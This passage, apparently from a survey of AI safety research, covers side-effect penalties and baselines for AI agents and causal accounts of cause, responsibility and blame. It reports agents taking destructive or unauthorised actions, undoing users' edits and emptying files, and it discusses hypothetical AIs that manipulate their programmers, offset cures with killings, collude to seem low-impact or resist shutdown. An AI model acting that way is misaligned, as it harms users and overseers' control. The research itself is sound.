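Newer penalties still use similar baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (January 2025) uses stepwise inaction for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave: it penalizes the agent only once for each action and never for not acting. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes inaction as the usual baseline in research on side effects. It also discusses a related reference point that Kosoy proposed in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human.

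Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. Several smaller models score each possible action, and the penalty adds up the differences between those scores and their scores for a cautious baseline action, such as deferring or doing nothing. The baseline is the most cautious option rather than what would happen without the agent. They tested the method on text-based adventure games, which have no option to do nothing, so they used the available action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline. In one game, the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, while the average reward stayed about the same (54.0 without the penalty and 55.5 with it).

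*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) explains that such penalties are hard to use more widely because existing impact measures need to observe the state of the world, which advanced agents in open-ended environments cannot fully do. Harmful side effects are still a problem. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

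Several benchmarks from 2026 measure side effects without calculating what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, compares a business database after each run with the same database at the start. This starting-state baseline should cause little trouble here, because each run has its own fresh copy of the database. When Khurdi replayed identical runs, only the timestamps differed, and the comparison ignores such columns.

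The agents themselves still behaved randomly. In 2,128 runs with nine models, no model damaged the database in every run of a task. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage during development, a single run would have missed the problem 80% of the time on average. Repeated runs estimate how likely an agent is to cause damage, whereas a counterfactual about one run is about what would have happened in that run.

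*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses permission as its standard. Its benchmark has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes that the user has authorised. Any other change counts as collateral damage, apart from minor bookkeeping:

collateral damage = changes the agent made − changes it had permission to make

This measure counts only the agent's own changes, so it would not give an agent a reason to interfere with other people's work. But someone has to write down the permissions for every task. The 11 models tested caused collateral damage in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The overall rate ranged from 5.5% for the best model to 25.9% for the worst. It was highest, at 38.8%, on ambiguous requests, where the agent was supposed to ask a question before changing anything. These figures measure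 unauthorised changes, which are not necessarily harmful. If only changes visible outside the organisation count, the overall rate falls to 7.6%.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead has a separate test for a particular kind of harm in each coding task. In one task, the user asks for a script that adds one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent did this by emptying the file that the user had not asked it to change. On average, the agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without the designated harm. These numbers do not show how often such harm occurs in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues chose the 150 tasks from those that had already led some weaker agent to cause the harm.

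Developers also train agents to avoid particular side effects. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of training agents on examples of mistakes. None of the agents learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request was ambiguous.

OpenAI found that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not undoing them. Like the sushi test, this training concerns whether an agent leaves other people's changes alone. Because OpenAI rewarded that behaviour directly, the training did not depend on a general formula for what would have happened without the model.

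## Where the two readings give different side-effect penalties

Simulators that compute inaction baselines intervene on the agent's action. Backtracking would change the penalty most where inaction would be evidence about something else, such as the weather the agent was responding to. Few published works compare the two readings for side-effect penalties, so the example below is new and derived from the published definitions.

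### A power plant in a storm

An agent runs a power plant. On any day there is a storm (S = 1) with probability 0.1, and storms always damage buildings in the town (D = 1). The agent shuts the plant down (A = 1) in every storm, unless a rare software fault (N = 1, with probability 0.01) stops it from acting. A shutdown causes an outage (O = 1). S and N are independent background variables, and the equations are:

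D := S
A := S and not N
O := A

The penalty is the number of effects, out of damage (D) and outage (O), whose values differ from what they would be if the agent did nothing (A* = 0). Today there is a storm and no fault, so the agent has shut the plant down, and D and O are both 1.

An intervention sets A to 0 and leaves the storm as it was. The buildings are still damaged, but there is no outage, so the penalty is 1.

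Backtracking keeps the equation for A, so the agent does nothing only if there is no storm or if the fault occurs. In Lucas and Kemp's model with a stability of 0.9, each background variable has a 0.1 chance of being redrawn:

P(S* = 0 | S = 1) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
P(N* = 1 | N = 0) = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

The probability of a storm and a fault is 0.91 × 0.001 = 0.00091. Given that the agent does nothing, the probability of no storm is therefore 0.09/(0.09 + 0.00091), or about 0.99. The outage always counts as a difference and the damage counts 99% of the time, so the average penalty is 1.99, 0.99 of which is for storm damage that the agent did not cause.

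Changing the stability barely reduces the penalty, which falls from 1.999 at a stability of 0 to 1.989 as the stability approaches 1. A higher stability makes a change in the weather and a new fault less likely by the same factor, and calm days remain 90 times as common as faults. At a stability of exactly 1, the background cannot change, so inaction is infeasible.

The scope matters much more. If only N may differ, as de Aguas and Jullum's method allows, the storm still occurs, the fault explains the inaction, and the penalty is 1. Changing N has the same consequences as the intervention because N affects the rest of the model only through A.

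The penalty also depends on which backtracking rule the designer uses. Liu and colleagues move each background to the nearest feasible one. Here, removing the storm and adding the fault are equally small changes, and their rule allows any mixture of the two, so the penalty could be anything from 1 to 2. They also describe a version of probabilistic backtracking that keeps only the most probable background. With the weights above, that is a calm day without a fault, so the penalty is 2.

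| What may differ from the actual world | Is there still a storm? | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's action, by intervention | Yes | 1 |
| The fault only | Yes | 1 |
| Storm and fault, with stability 0.9 | About 1% of the time | 1.99 |
| Storm and fault, most probable background only | No | 2 |
| Storm and fault, nearest background | Undetermined | 1 to 2 |

### What the agent would learn

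Suppose the agent earns 1.5 for each shutdown in a storm, and the penalty has a weight of 1. With the interventionist penalty, a shutdown brings a net gain of 0.5, so the agent learns to shut the plant down. With the backtracking penalty at stability 0.9, it brings a net loss of 0.49. An agent that never shut the plant down would lose only 0.09 in a storm, so the agent learns to leave the plant running. (The 0.09 arises because the alternative background may lack the storm even when the agent really did nothing.)

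The backtracking penalty also depends on the agent's reasons for acting. Suppose a second agent ignores the weather and shuts the plant down on one random day in ten. If it does so on a stormy day, its inaction would have been no evidence against the storm, so the storm persists with probability 0.91 and the penalty is 1.09. The first agent's penalty for the same action in the same storm is 1.99. Averaged over all days, the penalty is 0.197 a day for the first agent and 0.118 for the second, although they shut the plant down about equally often. The backtracking penalty therefore discourages an agent from responding to conditions. An interventionist penalty does not, because do(A = 0) removes the equation that contains the agent's policy.

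A third agent shuts the plant down every day, whatever happens, so its equation is A := 1. The interventionist penalty is 1 every day. The backtracking penalty is undefined, because no storm, calm or fault would make A equal 0, which makes "had it done nothing" infeasible. If the program treats an undefined penalty as zero, an agent can avoid all penalties by always acting, and the agents that most need a penalty would receive none.

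Many agents occasionally choose actions at random during training to explore, which makes inaction feasible. The designer could also add an override switch like the one von Kügelgen and colleagues use to represent interventions. But the backtracking penalty is sensible only if its scope is limited to the random choice or the switch, in which case it equals the interventionist penalty.

### When doing nothing is a strange thing to do

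The storm is an easy case for intervention because leaving a power plant running is an ordinary thing to do. Driving is harder because a car crashes if nobody steers it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a baseline should represent a safe policy. Going back to the moment the agent started doesn't always provide one, because the agent may have taken over a moving car from a human.

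Removing drivers also gives odd results. If the baseline for each driver is never having left home, we can tell what difference a single driver made to the traffic. But if we remove all the drivers at once, the roads are always empty, and every ordinary journey differs from a baseline in which a car could go at any speed.

Backtracking makes some no-op worlds more normal. Krakovna and colleagues' coffee-spilling agent gets no penalty because its no-op baseline contains a crash, which would also spill the coffee. If we instead hold the driving policy fixed, the agent leaves the wheel alone only when the road is straight. If it had not steered, the road would have been straight and the coffee would still be in the cup, so the agent would be penalized for the spill.

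This is the right result if careless driving spilled the coffee. But if the bend was so sharp that any driver would have spilled it, the agent is penalized for the shape of the road, because backtracking removes the bend from the counterfactual. The plant's agent was penalized for the storm in the same way.

A better default action handles both cases. If the baseline is what an ordinary careful driver would have done on the same road, a careless agent is penalized for the coffee and an agent on an impossible bend is not. The designer still computes this baseline by intervention, replacing the agent's action with careful steering instead of a no-op. The problem in the driving example therefore comes from using a no-op as the default, and fixing it doesn't require backtracking.

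Finding such a default is difficult. Lindner and colleagues suggest designing one from expert knowledge, but say this can take a long time and is not always feasible. They regard finding safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem, which must be solved before these penalties can be used for such tasks. In the discussion of Vika's post on baselines, Turner suggests training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen, and comparing the agent with it at each step. This would not penalize any harm that the simpler policy would also have done.

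Vika replies to another commenter that a baseline is meant to show what happens by default, not what should happen, so that the agent is not penalized for effects it did not cause. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid. A careful-driver baseline is less general because someone has to decide what counts as careful.

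Neither remedy helps much where small changes grow quickly. Lindner and colleagues note that in such environments even a routine action like moving leads to a very different world than a no-op would. The agent does nothing if the penalty weight is large, and may cause real harm if it is small. Agents that predict consequences in more detail have a greater incentive to do nothing, because they foresee more differences. Backtracking could make this worse, since a change that begins earlier has longer to spread.

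### One action or the whole policy

An intervention on a single action doesn't change what other people expect. Suppose the town sent its human operators home because the agent handles storms. If the agent does nothing today, nobody else shuts the plant down, because everybody is still relying on the agent. So the baseline has no outage, and the penalty for the shutdown is 1.

The second baseline replaces the agent's whole policy, from the day of its installation, with one that never acts. The town would have noticed and kept its operators, who would have shut the plant down in this storm too. Both worlds have an outage, so the penalty is 0. The first baseline measures what today's shutdown changed, given that people were relying on the agent, while the second measures the effect of having this policy at all.

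Replacing every action with a no-op is also slightly different from never installing the agent because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. For example, an idle agent in the control room might mislead the operators for a while. Krakovna and colleagues use the no-op definition.

Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a website about AI alignment, describes a policy-level penalty. It fixes a null policy π₀, under which the AI does nothing, and makes the penalty for another policy π proportional to

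E[ ‖(o | π₀) − (o | π)‖ ]

where o is the outcome and the double bars measure the distance between two outcomes. The expected distance includes everyone's reactions to the AI, so the AI has a reason to control those reactions. Told to cure cancer with as little impact as possible, it might alter its programmers so that they behaved as if it had taken the null action. It might also keep the world's death rate constant by killing as many people as it cured. Paying an agent for as long as its task stays done can remove the incentive to undo the task, but Lindner and colleagues object that this also gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off.

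Action-level penalties have the opposite weakness. In Vika's red-light example, an agent accelerates a car along a straight road towards its goal. After that, a no-op keeps the car moving at the same speed, through a red light and into a pedestrian. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not the collision later happens. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to brake and may even be penalized for braking. Under a baseline in which the agent never set off, the pedestrian is unharmed, which gives the agent a reason to stop at the light.

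As a compromise for tasks with infrequent rewards, Vika also proposes restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. Until the next reward, the agent is still responsible for what it has set in motion, but it has no reason to undo the task it has just completed. Naiff and Goel, who also accept some short-term offsetting, warn that undoing an old change can hurt people who have since based decisions on it.

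The choice between the two readings also matters when the penalty compares policies. Towns with many storms are more likely to install a storm-handling agent. On the backtracking reading, a town without the agent may therefore have had better weather, and the penalty then counts the effects of the local climate against the agent. To avoid this, the reason for the agent's absence must be unrelated to anything else the penalty measures.

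### A world in which the AI never came on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe a design that provides such a reason. The signal that switches the AI on has to pass along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't and the AI stays off. The AI maximises

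U = u − μR

where u is its task goal, R is the penalty and μ is the penalty's weight. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that no gain on the task can justify an unlimited impact.

One version of R uses a long list of facts about the world, which together form a description V:

R = max |P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X)|, taken over all possible descriptions v

The list must leave out facts tied directly to whether the AI is on. The AI's own electricity use would immediately reveal whether it is on, but the electricity use of the whole county might not. Comparing probabilities also keeps chance effects from counting as impact. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter's whim then decides an extremely close election. They think this should count as low impact, because many other small events could also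 have swung the result.

The two readings agree here because of how the wire works. Let W = 1 if the gas blocks the signal, so that X := 1 − W, and let E be all the other background variables. Suppose W is independent of E and affects the world only through the AI. Then the outcome is some function g(X, E).

- An intervention sets X to 0 and leaves E alone, so the outcome is g(0, E).
- Backtracking keeps the equation for X and changes W to 1. Nothing in E has to change, so the outcome is again g(0, E).
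- Learning that X = 0 shows only that the gas blocked the signal. It gives no information about E, so the conditional probabilities are those of g(0, E) too.

If the backtracking scope also includes E, individual worlds may differ, but the overall probabilities stay the same in Lucas and Kemp's model. Armstrong and Levinstein use conditional probabilities for simplicity, and note that a counterfactual supposition might be better for measuring what X causes. The choice makes no difference with an independent wire, but it would matter if hot weather made the gas more likely to block the signal, because ¬X would then be evidence of a heatwave, and the difference in temperature would count as the AI's impact.

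If the plant's agent had such a wire, the probability of storm damage would be 0.1 whether the agent was on or off. The probability of damage together with an outage would be 0.099 with the agent on and 0 with it off, so R would be 0.099, all of it due to the shutdowns. Conditioning on the agent's *inaction* instead would bring back the original problem, because the probability of damage is only about 0.001 on days when the agent does nothing.

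The design has several drawbacks. If the AI failed to start, its engineers would probably doubt their estimate of the wire's reliability and try again, so the comparison world might soon contain the same AI. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box, so that people cannot see whether it is on and its existence alone has no visible effect. They leave the problem of retries to other proposed methods.

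There may also be no penalty weight μ at which the AI is both safe and useful. If one starts with a μ large enough to keep the AI from acting and lowers it step by step, the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. News that the AI had done anything at all could affect economic policy or the future of AI research, so every useful action might count as a large impact.

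Armstrong and Levinstein consider exempting the AI's output from the penalty so that the AI can do useful work. If the AI is off, another system sends a random message, and R compares only worlds with the same message. This discourages the AI from influencing the world in other ways, but the message can still be dangerous.

A more cautious version exempts only a particular success. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or, if the AI is off, a stock is picked at random. People later announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others, which a random pick would do one time in a thousand. R then compares worlds in which they announced a success, so the AI can make success more likely but should otherwise leave the world much as a lucky guess would have.

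Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two AIs aiming a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Each calculates one coordinate and has an objective that counts only worlds in which the other is off. The laser would miss in those worlds, so each AI can give the correct coordinate and still count as having a low impact. Together they deflect the asteroid. This fails if the AIs can see each other, because each would then have to act as though the other were off while observing that it was on.

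AIs could combine to do harm in the same way. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing that this can happen when two AIs share a task and either would finish it alone if the other did nothing. Each concludes that it has almost no impact, because the other does the same work in the world each uses for comparison. Both readings have this problem if the comparison world leaves out only one AI, so a designer using backup systems or many copies of one model also has to decide how many to leave out at once.

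## Causes and degrees of responsibility under each reading

When either of two AIs would have finished a task alone, removing one does not change whether the task gets finished. The same problem arises in assigning responsibility. Courts commonly ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's act, and lawyers call an act that passes this test a but-for cause. The test fails to identify a cause when something else would have produced the same harm without it.

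In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's equally accurate rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw is not a but-for cause. Billy's throw is not one either. Yet most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not.

Philosophers call this pre-emption, when one process produces the outcome and cuts off another that would have produced it. In overdetermination, both processes run to completion, as when two fatal bullets hit a victim at once. The but-for test fails there too, because it implies that neither gunman caused the death.

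### Holding the actual facts fixed

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Recent work on explaining neural networks, such as *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026), uses this modified version.

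Take a causal model with background u. The candidate cause X = x may describe one variable or several. It is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other variables, and a different value x′ for X, such that φ is false under do(X = x′, W = w), where w stands for the values that W actually had.
- **AC3.** No smaller part of X = x satisfies AC2.

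AC2 is the but-for test if W is empty, and otherwise a but-for test with some true facts held fixed. AC3 rules out causes with unnecessary parts, so "Suzy threw and sneezed" does not count as a cause.

The model for the rocks needs variables for the hits as well as the throws, because only the hits distinguish the two children. Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if it shatters. The background decides who throws, and the other equations are:

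SH := ST
BH := BT and not SH
BS := SH or BH

In fact both children threw, so ST, BT, SH and BS are all 1, and BH is 0.

Suzy's throw satisfies AC1, since she threw and the bottle shattered. For AC2, we can let W contain only BH, held at its actual value of 0. If ST is then set to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives. AC3 holds because a single event has no smaller part. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause of the shattering.

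Billy's throw satisfies AC1 too, but it fails AC2. If BT is 0, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle still shatters, even with ST, SH or BH held at its actual value. Billy's throw also can't be part of a larger cause, because any change that keeps the bottle intact must alter Suzy's throw or her hit. Each of those is already a cause alone, so AC3 rules out combining it with Billy's throw.

The 2001 and 2005 versions reached the same verdict differently. They let W take values it did not actually have, which allowed the supposition that Billy did not throw, and they needed an extra condition to keep Billy from counting as a cause by the same argument. The 2001 version gave the wrong verdict in another case, where A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner dead with another gun. It counted A's loading as a cause of the death because it allowed the supposition that B had shot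 and C had not. The modified version does not allow this supposition, because it isn't what happened.

The same pattern appears in an automated lending decision in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026). Changing only the applicant's gender does not change the outcome, because the model recomputes whether the applicant failed a check. When the researchers hold the result of that check at its actual value, gender is a cause. No set of facts held fixed in this way makes the applicant's credit a cause.

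Under the modified definition, overdetermining events are only parts of a cause. In the basic firing squad, stopping rifleman A alone does not save the prisoner, whatever else we hold fixed, but stopping both riflemen does. The two shots together are therefore a cause. The captain's signal is a cause by itself, since without it neither rifleman shoots.

The worlds that AC2 relies on can be strange. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, to make the bodyguard look good. The man survives. If the poison is held fixed, his survival depends on the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of it. Halpern finds this unreasonable and proposes to ignore worlds that are less normal than the actual one, including the one where the assassin poisons coffee that contains no antidote. But the world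 that makes Suzy's throw a cause is also strange, because Billy's accurate rock fails to hit an intact bottle. Halpern's proposal therefore requires someone to judge that the first world is too abnormal to count and the second is not.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

A voter in an 11–0 election seems less responsible for the result than a voter in a 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure the difference as

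degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the least number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. In the 6–5 election, every winning vote is already decisive, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so the degree is 1/6. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

This formula uses the 2001 definition of cause. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) adapts the formula to the modified definition. The degree is 1/k, where k is now the number of variables in the cause plus the number held fixed. Each vote in an 11–0 result still has degree 1/6, since any six of the votes form a cause. If a plan requires five tasks and nobody does any of them, each omission has degree 1/5. In the firing squad, the captain's signal has degree 1 and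 each rifleman's shot has degree 1/2.

Suzy's degree is less stable. In the full model, Chockler and Halpern give her 1, because holding Billy's miss at its actual value does not count as a change. They add that one might refuse to consider a world in which Billy's accurate throw misses. The closest acceptable world is then one where Billy does not throw, which takes one change, so her degree falls to 1/2. The newer formula gives 1/2 without this restriction, because it also counts facts held fixed. Suzy does the same thing in each case, so these numbers are better for comparing people within one scheme than as absolute measures of responsibility.

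Counting changes also treats a slight turn of a steering wheel like a full one. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) replaces the count with a distance d for machines with continuous inputs, and defines the degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + d). This makes the choice of closeness measure explicit, but the degree depends on the units. A distance of 1 gives a degree of 1/2, while the same distance in units a thousand times smaller gives about 1/1000.

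Blame also depends on what the agent believed. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(M, u) · (degree of responsibility in M with background u)

The sum covers every model M and background u that the agent considered possible before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. Each of the ten has blame 1/10.

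Deciding which beliefs should count when assigning blame is a legal and moral question. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effect has no blame for a death it causes, relative to their actual beliefs. A lawyer would reply that the side effect is well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The doctor's blame is high relative to what they should have known.

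A party can also be to blame for an outcome it did not cause. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river, after which the fish die. If it takes 120 kg to kill the fish, both companies are but-for causes. If it takes 80 kg, only the larger polluter is a cause, although the law would usually count the smaller one as contributing. Suppose the threshold is 80 kg and the smaller company had thought its neighbour equally likely to dump 50 kg or 100 kg. Its own 60 kg would be decisive if the neighbour dumped 50 kg but make no difference if the neighbour dumped 100 kg, so its degree of blame is 1/2.

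Computing these scores takes a lot of work because there are many combinations of variables to change and hold fixed. The first method guaranteed to find every actual cause in a model without feedback came only in November 2026, in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* by Woydt, Kersting and colleagues. In the rock-throwing example, it finds exactly two causes, Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit. In tests, it was practical for models of up to 15 variables, which is small compared with the record of a working AI system.

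### Moral responsibility for AI systems

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), by Sander Beckers, who also co-wrote *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, proposes a definition of responsibility that uses only interventions. The definition is meant both for judging AI systems and for AI systems to use in their own decisions. An agent that performs action a is responsible for outcome O if it had control over the action, the action caused O, and the agent believed it could have avoided being responsible by acting differently. Beckers treats any action that results from the correct operation of an AI's program as under the AI's control, so only the causal and epistemic conditions remain to be checked for such actions.

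Beckers bases the causal condition on the legal scholar Richard Wright's idea that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). The event must belong to a set of actual facts that guarantees the outcome whatever else happens, and the set must not guarantee it without the event. Indirect causes work through a chain of such links. Beckers adds the counterfactual requirement that some alternative to the event would not have produced the outcome along the same path or any part of it. Under this "counterfactual NESS" test, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not.

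It differs from the modified Halpern–Pearl definition in a case that Beckers takes from Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders an obedient gang to join in a murder, and they all shoot at once. Any one shot would have killed the victim. With D for the leader's act, X for a follower's and Y for the death, the equations are:

X := D
Y := X or D

If the leader had not acted, nobody would have shot, so the leader's action (D = 1) is a cause by itself. Changing the follower's shot (X) alone doesn't save the victim. Changing both does, but AC3 excludes X because changing D alone is enough. Only the leader's action is therefore a cause, which Rosenberg and Glymour call "a morally intolerable result". Under counterfactual NESS, the follower's shot is also a cause, because it guarantees the death and holding fire would not have caused it.

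A defender of the modified definition could add a variable Z that is 1 if only the leader's bullet hits. Z is actually 0. If it is kept at 0 and the follower doesn't shoot, the victim lives, so the follower's shot becomes a cause. Halpern does something similar for a forest fire with two sources, and sees the fact that a more detailed model can give a different answer as a strength. For an investigation it is a weakness, because the follower's guilt then depends on whether someone thought to include Z.

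Beckers's epistemic condition requires an alternative action a′ for which one of these holds, by the agent's own probabilities:

1. Pr(O | do(a)) > Pr(O | do(a′)), so that a′ would have made the outcome less likely.
2. The two probabilities are equal, but a was more likely than a′ to *cause* the outcome.

Beckers considers the probability of the outcome before the probability of being a cause, so that agents cannot excuse making an outcome more likely by saying that they were less likely to be a cause of it. Suppose a bomb explodes if either of two switches is on, and an assassin thinks that an accomplice will turn on the first with probability 0.6. Turning on the second switch makes the explosion certain, but is a cause only if the first is off, which has probability 0.4. Leaving the second switch off has a 0.6 chance of being a cause, because one of the bomb's detonators works only when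 the first switch is on and the second is off. An assassin who only minimised the chance of being a cause would therefore turn the second switch on.

The second clause deals with the firing squad. If every rifleman is certain that the others will shoot, no single shot makes the death more likely, and the first clause alone would leave nobody responsible. But each rifleman could have avoided being a cause of the death without making it more likely, so each is responsible.

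Beckers also defines a degree. Among the actions that make O least likely, let a″ be one that is least likely to cause it. For a responsible agent,

degree = [Pr(O | do(a)) − Pr(O | do(a″))] + α · max(0, Pr(a causes O) − Pr(a″ causes O))

where α sets the weight of the second term. A rifleman who is certain that the other will shoot gets 0 + α · 1 = α. If he thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the other will refuse, he gets 0.1 + α. "He would have died anyway" therefore reduces responsibility on this account but does not remove it.

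### When the past may vary

Halpern and Pass carry the Halpern–Pearl idea over to any theory of counterfactuals, including those that allow backtracking. On their definition, A is a cause of B if:

- A and B are both true;
- there is a true statement C such that, if A had been false and C had still been true, B would have been false;
- no weaker statement could take the place of A.

C has the same role as the held variables W, and the modeller chooses which statements may serve as C. Halpern and Pass prove that, with a suitable choice, the definition agrees with the modified definition in causal models.

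They apply this to their ordering of worlds for the rock-throwing example, on which Suzy would not have thrown if Billy had not. The background is written as two digits, the first being 1 if Suzy throws and 0 if she doesn't, and the second doing the same for Billy. The actual background is 11, and the closest other world has background 00. "If Billy had not thrown, the bottle would not have shattered" is true on this ordering, so Billy's throw becomes a cause.

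Including "the background is 11" in C prevents backtracking, so Billy's throw is no longer a cause. Holding only some of the earlier causes fixed allows only some backtracking. The modeller has to require the added fact in every C, because the definition needs only one suitable C. If a C that omits the background is also available, Billy's throw still counts as a cause.

Halpern and Pass offer the ordering only as an illustration. It fits the original story poorly, because the world with background 10, in which only Billy holds back, obeys the same equations and differs less from what happened. If that world is the closest, the bottle still shatters without Billy's throw. Adding facts about the throws and hits to C makes no difference, because all of them except Billy's throw are the same in that world as in the actual one. Billy's throw is then not a cause, even though the past was free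 to vary.

Suzy's throw is still a cause. Let C be the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. If Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had not hit, then under unbroken equations Billy could not have thrown either, and the bottle would have survived. Backtracking gives the same result as the modified definition, but it doesn't require a strange world in which an accurate throw misses.

The problem is harder to avoid if the children throw only when a friend shouts "now", and both always obey. Under backtracking, if Billy had not thrown, there would have been no shout, so Suzy would not have thrown either and the bottle would not have broken. Billy's throw therefore counts as a cause, although Suzy's rock broke the bottle and Billy's never touched it. In the original story, the wrong verdict came from the choice of closest world. Here background 00 is the only lawful alternative, so the error comes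 from backtracking itself. When two acts share a cause, undoing one by changing that cause also undoes the other, and the first act is credited with the effects of both.

Another example from Halpern and Pass shows that the choice of closest world can matter even if nothing in the past changes. Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. On the Halpern–Pearl definition, his running away is a cause, because AC2 requires only that *some* alternative would have prevented the explosion, and entering the right code would have. On the new definition, if C may not contain "or", the answer depends on what Bob would have entered in the closest world where he stays. Running away is then a cause if he knows the code but not if he doesn't, which seems more reasonable. But if C may be "Bob runs away or enters the right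 code", which is true because he ran, then supposing that he did not run forces him to enter the right code, so running away is a cause even if he doesn't know it.

With a one-digit code, however, the Halpern–Pearl verdict seems right because Bob could have tried all ten digits. The new definition may clear him because his first guess would have been wrong.

Beckers's degree of responsibility is more gradual. If Bob has one try and doesn't know the code, his degree of responsibility for running away is (1 + α) · 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the long code and (1 + α) · 0.1 for the short one. The calculation needs no similarity ordering, because Bob's probabilities reflect what he knew.

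### Common causes, and how the agent came to act

The firing squad example shows how far responsibility can spread if judgments of causation allow backtracking. The example here includes a clerk who always writes down the captain's signal (R := C) and whose note affects nothing else. In a second version, the captain also shoots, so that D := A or B or C. The table's verdicts follow from the published definitions, and its backtracking column uses the but-for test with every equation intact.

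| Event | Modified Halpern–Pearl | The same, if the captain also shoots | Counterfactual NESS, either version | Backtracking, either version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain signals | cause | cause | cause | cause |
| Rifleman A shoots | part of a cause | not a cause | cause | cause |
| Clerk writes a note | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause | cause |

Backtracking counts the clerk as a cause because, if there had been no note, there would have been no signal. Lewis excluded backtracking to avoid spurious causes of this kind. Backtracking also counts the obedient rifleman as a cause when the captain shoots too, which the modified definition does not, but only by an argument that applies equally to the clerk.

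The result is just as bad if the clerk sometimes forgets. Suppose the court's decision would differ with probability 0.1 and, independently, the clerk would forget with probability n. Without the note, the prisoner would have lived with probability 0.1/(0.1 + n − 0.1n), which is 0.92 for a careful clerk with n = 0.01 and 0.18 for a careless one with n = 0.5. The careful clerk would seem far more responsible for the death, merely because their notes are better evidence of orders.

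Restricting the scope to the clerk's own lapses solves this problem, because the order then stands, the prisoner dies, and the note is not a cause. But an intervention on the note already gives the same answer.

It is still useful to ask how an agent came to act. A rifleman who obeys an order and one who shoots out of malice may fire the same shot with the same effect. An AI agent's harmful action may come from a user's instruction, its training or a faulty sensor, and each calls for a different remedy. Beckers counts every output of a correctly running program as under the system's control, so the control condition does not distinguish an instruction from a habit learned in training. Beckers deliberately leaves wider questions of accountability aside. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) looks further back in the causal chain, using a retrospective analysis that measures how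 far an autonomous system's behaviour was intentional to help assign responsibility for unintended harm.

One can test whether earlier events are causes by intervening on them directly, without treating the agent's act as the cause of whatever led to it. Stopping the captain's signal saves the prisoner, so the signal is a cause, and showing this requires no backtracking from the shot. Intervening on the clerk's note does not change whether the prisoner dies, so the test does not count the note as a cause.

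Backtracking is more useful for deciding which earlier events to investigate. In the doctor's case, an investigator might ask how the patient could have ended up not getting the drug. Perhaps the most likely way is that the doctor would have measured the patient's blood pressure, so the investigator looks at the missing test. Intervening on the test then shows whether doing it would have saved the patient. Whether the doctor *ought* to have done it depends on the standards of medical practice, which neither kind of counterfactual supplies.

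## Harm and responsibility among several AI agents

Finding the cause of an outcome does not show that anyone was harmed, since an act can cause a recovery as well as a death. Showing harm also requires comparing what happened with a course of events in which the person would have been better off. Two groups of researchers defined harm with causal models in 2022, but they disagree about what to compare.

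### A default action or a default utility

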